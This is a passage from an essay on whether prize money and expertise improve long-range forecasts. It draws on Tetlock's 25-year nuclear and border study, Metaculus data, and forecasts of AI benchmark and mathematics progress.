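Rewards could work by attracting different people or by making the same people try harder, and an experiment would need to separate the two. An organiser could advertise a panel at two rates of pay and compare who joins. Once people had joined, the organiser could randomly assign some a flat fee and others a fee plus accuracy prizes, then compare their forecasts on five-year questions. A forecaster with a 10-point edge over the crowd needs about 400 independent questions to show it, and if prizes gave people an edge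 of only 5 points, they would need about 1,600. Few organisers could write 1,600 five-year questions about AI, let alone ones with independent answers.

### What old forecasts can teach

Looking up old forecasts would be much quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which makes many long-range forecasts about its own grants.

Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1967 that said electricity-generating capacity in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. Others are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast said that automation would have advanced by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could be true or false depending on what counts as a high-IQ machine. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. A 1980 forecast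 said that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is a good record if they were 50% confident in each, but a terrible one if they were 90% confident. Without a simple rule to compare the forecasts with, it is also hard to know whether the correct predictions were difficult to make. Nobody seems to have planned to check many of the forecasts, so the people who made them had little reason to be careful. The exercises weren't randomised experiments either, so they can't show what made some forecasters better than others.

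Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. It also assigned timing errors to forecasts that weren't about timing, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

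He found more value in Tetlock's earlier work, which used precise questions and numerical probabilities. Experts in that work captured only about 16% of the variation in outcomes on forecasts of one or two years, and about 13% on longer ones, mostly three to five years. That decline is smaller than suggested by Tetlock's often-cited claim that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

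The later tournaments that produced the superforecasters offer a similar hint. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were hardly better than chance at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and about as good as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer horizons. But a year is only one-twentieth of the wait until 2046, so the result is also compatible with other patterns.

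### Nuclear weapons and borders from 1988 to 2022

Tetlock and colleagues could extend the record to 25 years because a few of the old questions ran that long. In 1988, 13 people forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and also forecast which countries would break up or have their borders change. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the topic.

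They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. Lower Brier scores are better:

| Questions | How many changed | Always saying "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
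| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, experts and non-experts both beat a rule that predicted no change and a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors also grew with the time horizon two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

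This is real evidence of foresight over decades, but there is less of it than the statistics suggest. The nuclear comparison covers 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon. The country became a declared nuclear power in only ten of them, and all ten involve India, Pakistan or North Korea. The experts' advantage on those ten therefore depends on being right about three countries.

Tetlock and colleagues asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. The nuclear experts put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the non-experts. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the non-experts.

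In the same group, the nuclear experts were more accurate than the non-experts about the first 25 years, but over 100 years the experts put the chance of nuclear war at 40% and the non-experts put it at 42%. Because these forecasts are so close, picking the forecasters with the better short-range record gives almost no help in choosing a probability for 2097.

Skill at adding up risk over time might carry over to long-range forecasts. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and the years are independent, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. By the same arithmetic, a steady 10% risk every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. People who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly raised their forecasts for later dates by less than this, and nuclear experts came closest to the correct figures. An organiser could teach this arithmetic in an afternoon. It would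 help less with AI, where few people expect yearly chances to stay constant.

The study also can't show whether superforecasters' skill extends to forecasts decades ahead, because it compares people by their expertise in a subject. A nuclear expert's advantage may come from knowing which countries have weapons programmes, which stays useful for years. Some of the superforecasters' skill consists of following the news closely, which doesn't help them predict later events that current news doesn't cover.

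### Why distant questions can look easier

Larger datasets exist for shorter horizons, with about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record predictions and judge the results themselves. Forecasts made further ahead were slightly less accurate on Metaculus and slightly more accurate on PredictionBook, but both correlations were close to zero, at about 0.02.

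The confusion comes from mixing different questions together. Consider a question about whether a country's population will shrink over four years, and one about whether a close vote will pass in three months:

| Question | Brier score at the start | Brier score a month before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Population, 4 years | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Close vote, 3 months | 0.24 | 0.16 |

On each question, forecasts improve as the resolution date approaches. But the four-year population forecast is more accurate than the three-month vote forecast, because population changes slowly and close votes are hard to predict. Someone who pooled all four scores could wrongly conclude that people forecast better over longer periods.

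Longer questions on PredictionBook received more accurate forecasts on average. This may be because people choose long questions about things that change slowly, or about dramatic events that probably won't happen, for which forecasting "no" earns a good score. Within each question, forecasts made further from resolution were less accurate on both sites, by a small but statistically clear amount.

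These data can't be extrapolated to 2046. The longest Metaculus forecasts in them were made less than four years before resolution, and the 45,000 entries are repeated snapshots of the community forecast on only 557 questions. Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than a coin toss also depend heavily on the kind of curve fitted to the data. For Metaculus, one kind gives 3.6 years and another gives 75 days. For PredictionBook, the two estimates are 18 years and less than a day.

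Long-range questions that have already resolved are also an unrepresentative sample, because a question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve early only as yes. If someone now collects the twenty-year questions from 2016 that have resolved, the forecasters' probabilities will seem too low, even if their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A fair test has to include every question that opened at a given time and wait until all of them have resolved.

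### The AI questions that have resolved

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people for forecasts over several time horizons, so it may eventually provide a fair test of whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. On the first 38 questions to resolve, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

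On AI, both groups were much too cautious. The table shows the average probability they had given in 2022 to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

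The experts did better on AI, but that may not reflect better judgment. The experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and this optimism happened to make them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, the climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

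Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. It may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors any method that predicts they won't.

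The institute also found no link between accuracy on the 38 questions and views about the risks by 2100. The most and least accurate quarters of the participants gave similar answers about extinction. This weakens the case for settling the disagreement between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6% by checking who has been right so far. However, 38 questions is a small sample, and the four AI results in the table largely reflect a single surprise about how fast language models would improve.

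A better test comes in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves, eight years after the forecasts. One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute plans to compare accuracy at short and medium range, which would show whether skill lasts. The test would be stronger if the organisers ranked forecasters now by their scores on the 38 questions and published predictions based on that ranking before any 2030 results arrive.

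More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared a range of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected AI systems to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but the systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

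Todd's own forecasts also underestimated progress on benchmarks. He predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, by the end of 2026, but models had scored 53% by the end of 2025. He traces the errors partly to placing his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when AI stayed on the faster one. He had also expected scores to keep rising by the same number of points, but on a steady trend of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% is followed later by one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes. A bigger prize might have made him check sooner, but he needed a better model of progress to correct them.

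Some developments were as slow as forecasters expected, or slower. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 looks too high. Forecasts one year ahead have also been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results for several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where forecasters predicted 62% and models reached 82%.

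A good record on short-range forecasts can quickly stop being useful at longer ranges. Forecasters predicted FrontierMath results for the end of 2025 almost exactly, but models passed the LEAP experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 more than four years early. The two forecasts came from different people, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it fits the pattern of accuracy falling as forecasts reach further ahead.

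### A thirty-year forecast that lasted two years

Mathematicians have resolved a few questions that forecasters expected to stay open for a decade or more. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

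Right before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for the proof was around 2035, compared with the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz warns that many of those forecasts were probably stale, so people's actual expectations may have been somewhat earlier, though still far later than 2026. The AI model Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window in which the proof appeared. It gave the proof a 0.05% chance and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

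Professional knowledge didn't help much either. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, came in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

A much smaller crowd came closer. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters estimated when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2035, nearly twenty years earlier than the researchers' date, even though the condition was harder. The 17 may have made their forecasts after the researchers did, with more news to go on, but averaging a thousand people's answers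 plainly didn't produce an accurate date.

Some of these forecasts were better than their medians suggest. The 17 people gave about a 26% chance to a date before 2030. If that probability was right, an early result should not be very surprising. The question may also stay open for some time, since Alpöge worked with Claude and the proof has to appear in a journal.

A question with a fixed set of answers is easier to judge. In 2020, the Metaculus user isinlor posted *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and 230 people put the chance at 38%. If Metaculus counts the Navier–Stokes solution as a yes, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would get.

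The crowd did very well on a related question. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters gave a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out to be true if anyone settled it by 2100. Mathematicians had been gathering evidence for the hypothesis since the nineteenth century, but they had no comparable evidence about when a machine would be able to write the proof.

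### What no reward could have bought

Sceptics say the real limit on long-range forecasting is that rewards can't draw out knowledge that doesn't exist yet. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* makes this point about tournament forecasts of the distant future, which it compares to opinion polls. A forecast for 2046 depends on far more conditions than one for next month, and any of them can change. Tetlock and colleagues describe a stronger version of the sceptics' view, in which tiny accidents push history onto different paths and any apparent skill over decades is luck.

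Part of a crowd's expected Brier score comes from the gap between its forecast and the best possible forecast from today's evidence, and the rest would remain even if the crowd closed that gap. Rewards can reduce only the first part. Suppose the crowd says 60% on the 2046 question and the evidence supports 50%. The expected score is 0.26, and perfect incentives would lower it only to 0.25, which is hardly worth paying for. If the evidence instead supports 90% and the crowd still says 60%, the expected score is 0.18, and better research could halve it to 0.09. The case for incentives depends on many distant questions being like the second example, but sceptics think most are like the first.

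Tetlock's study contains an example of each. Careful people in 1997 could find out which governments had weapons programmes and felt threatened, and one expert named India, Pakistan and North Korea as the countries to worry about. Specialists had no such advantage on questions about borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, praises it for assessing forecasts systematically instead of singling out a good or bad past forecast.

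AI in 2046 resembles the border questions more than the nuclear ones in at least one way. Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that rarely change, in what they call a placid period. They expect accuracy to fall faster when change comes in bursts, and very little about AI has changed slowly in the last two years.

But some people had relevant knowledge that the crowds lacked. In Todd's scoring, company leaders were the most accurate group. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". It is easy to identify the best forecasters afterwards, but people who run AI companies have commercial reasons to be optimistic, so a forecaster in 2025 had good grounds for discounting what they said. Still, a reward that drew in more people from inside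 the companies might have moved the forecast in the right direction a year or two ahead, when the systems already existed in some form. People inside the companies today have no such knowledge of the systems of 2046.

Tetlock and colleagues complain that sceptics and optimists can both explain away any result. Sceptics can call a success a fluke or say the question was easy, and optimists can blame a failure on poor training or the wrong experts. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design a study together, take turns choosing the questions, and commit in advance to how far each possible result should change their minds.

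To test the argument about incentives, such a study could vary pay and information separately. Some forecasters would get a flat fee and others large prizes for accuracy. Half of each group would also get a thorough briefing, ideally with contributions from people who work at AI companies. If prizes improved five-year forecasts even without the briefing, forecasters had been leaving useful evidence unread. If only the briefing helped, sponsors should spend their money on research. If neither helped, the result would support the sceptics, at least for forecasts five years ahead.
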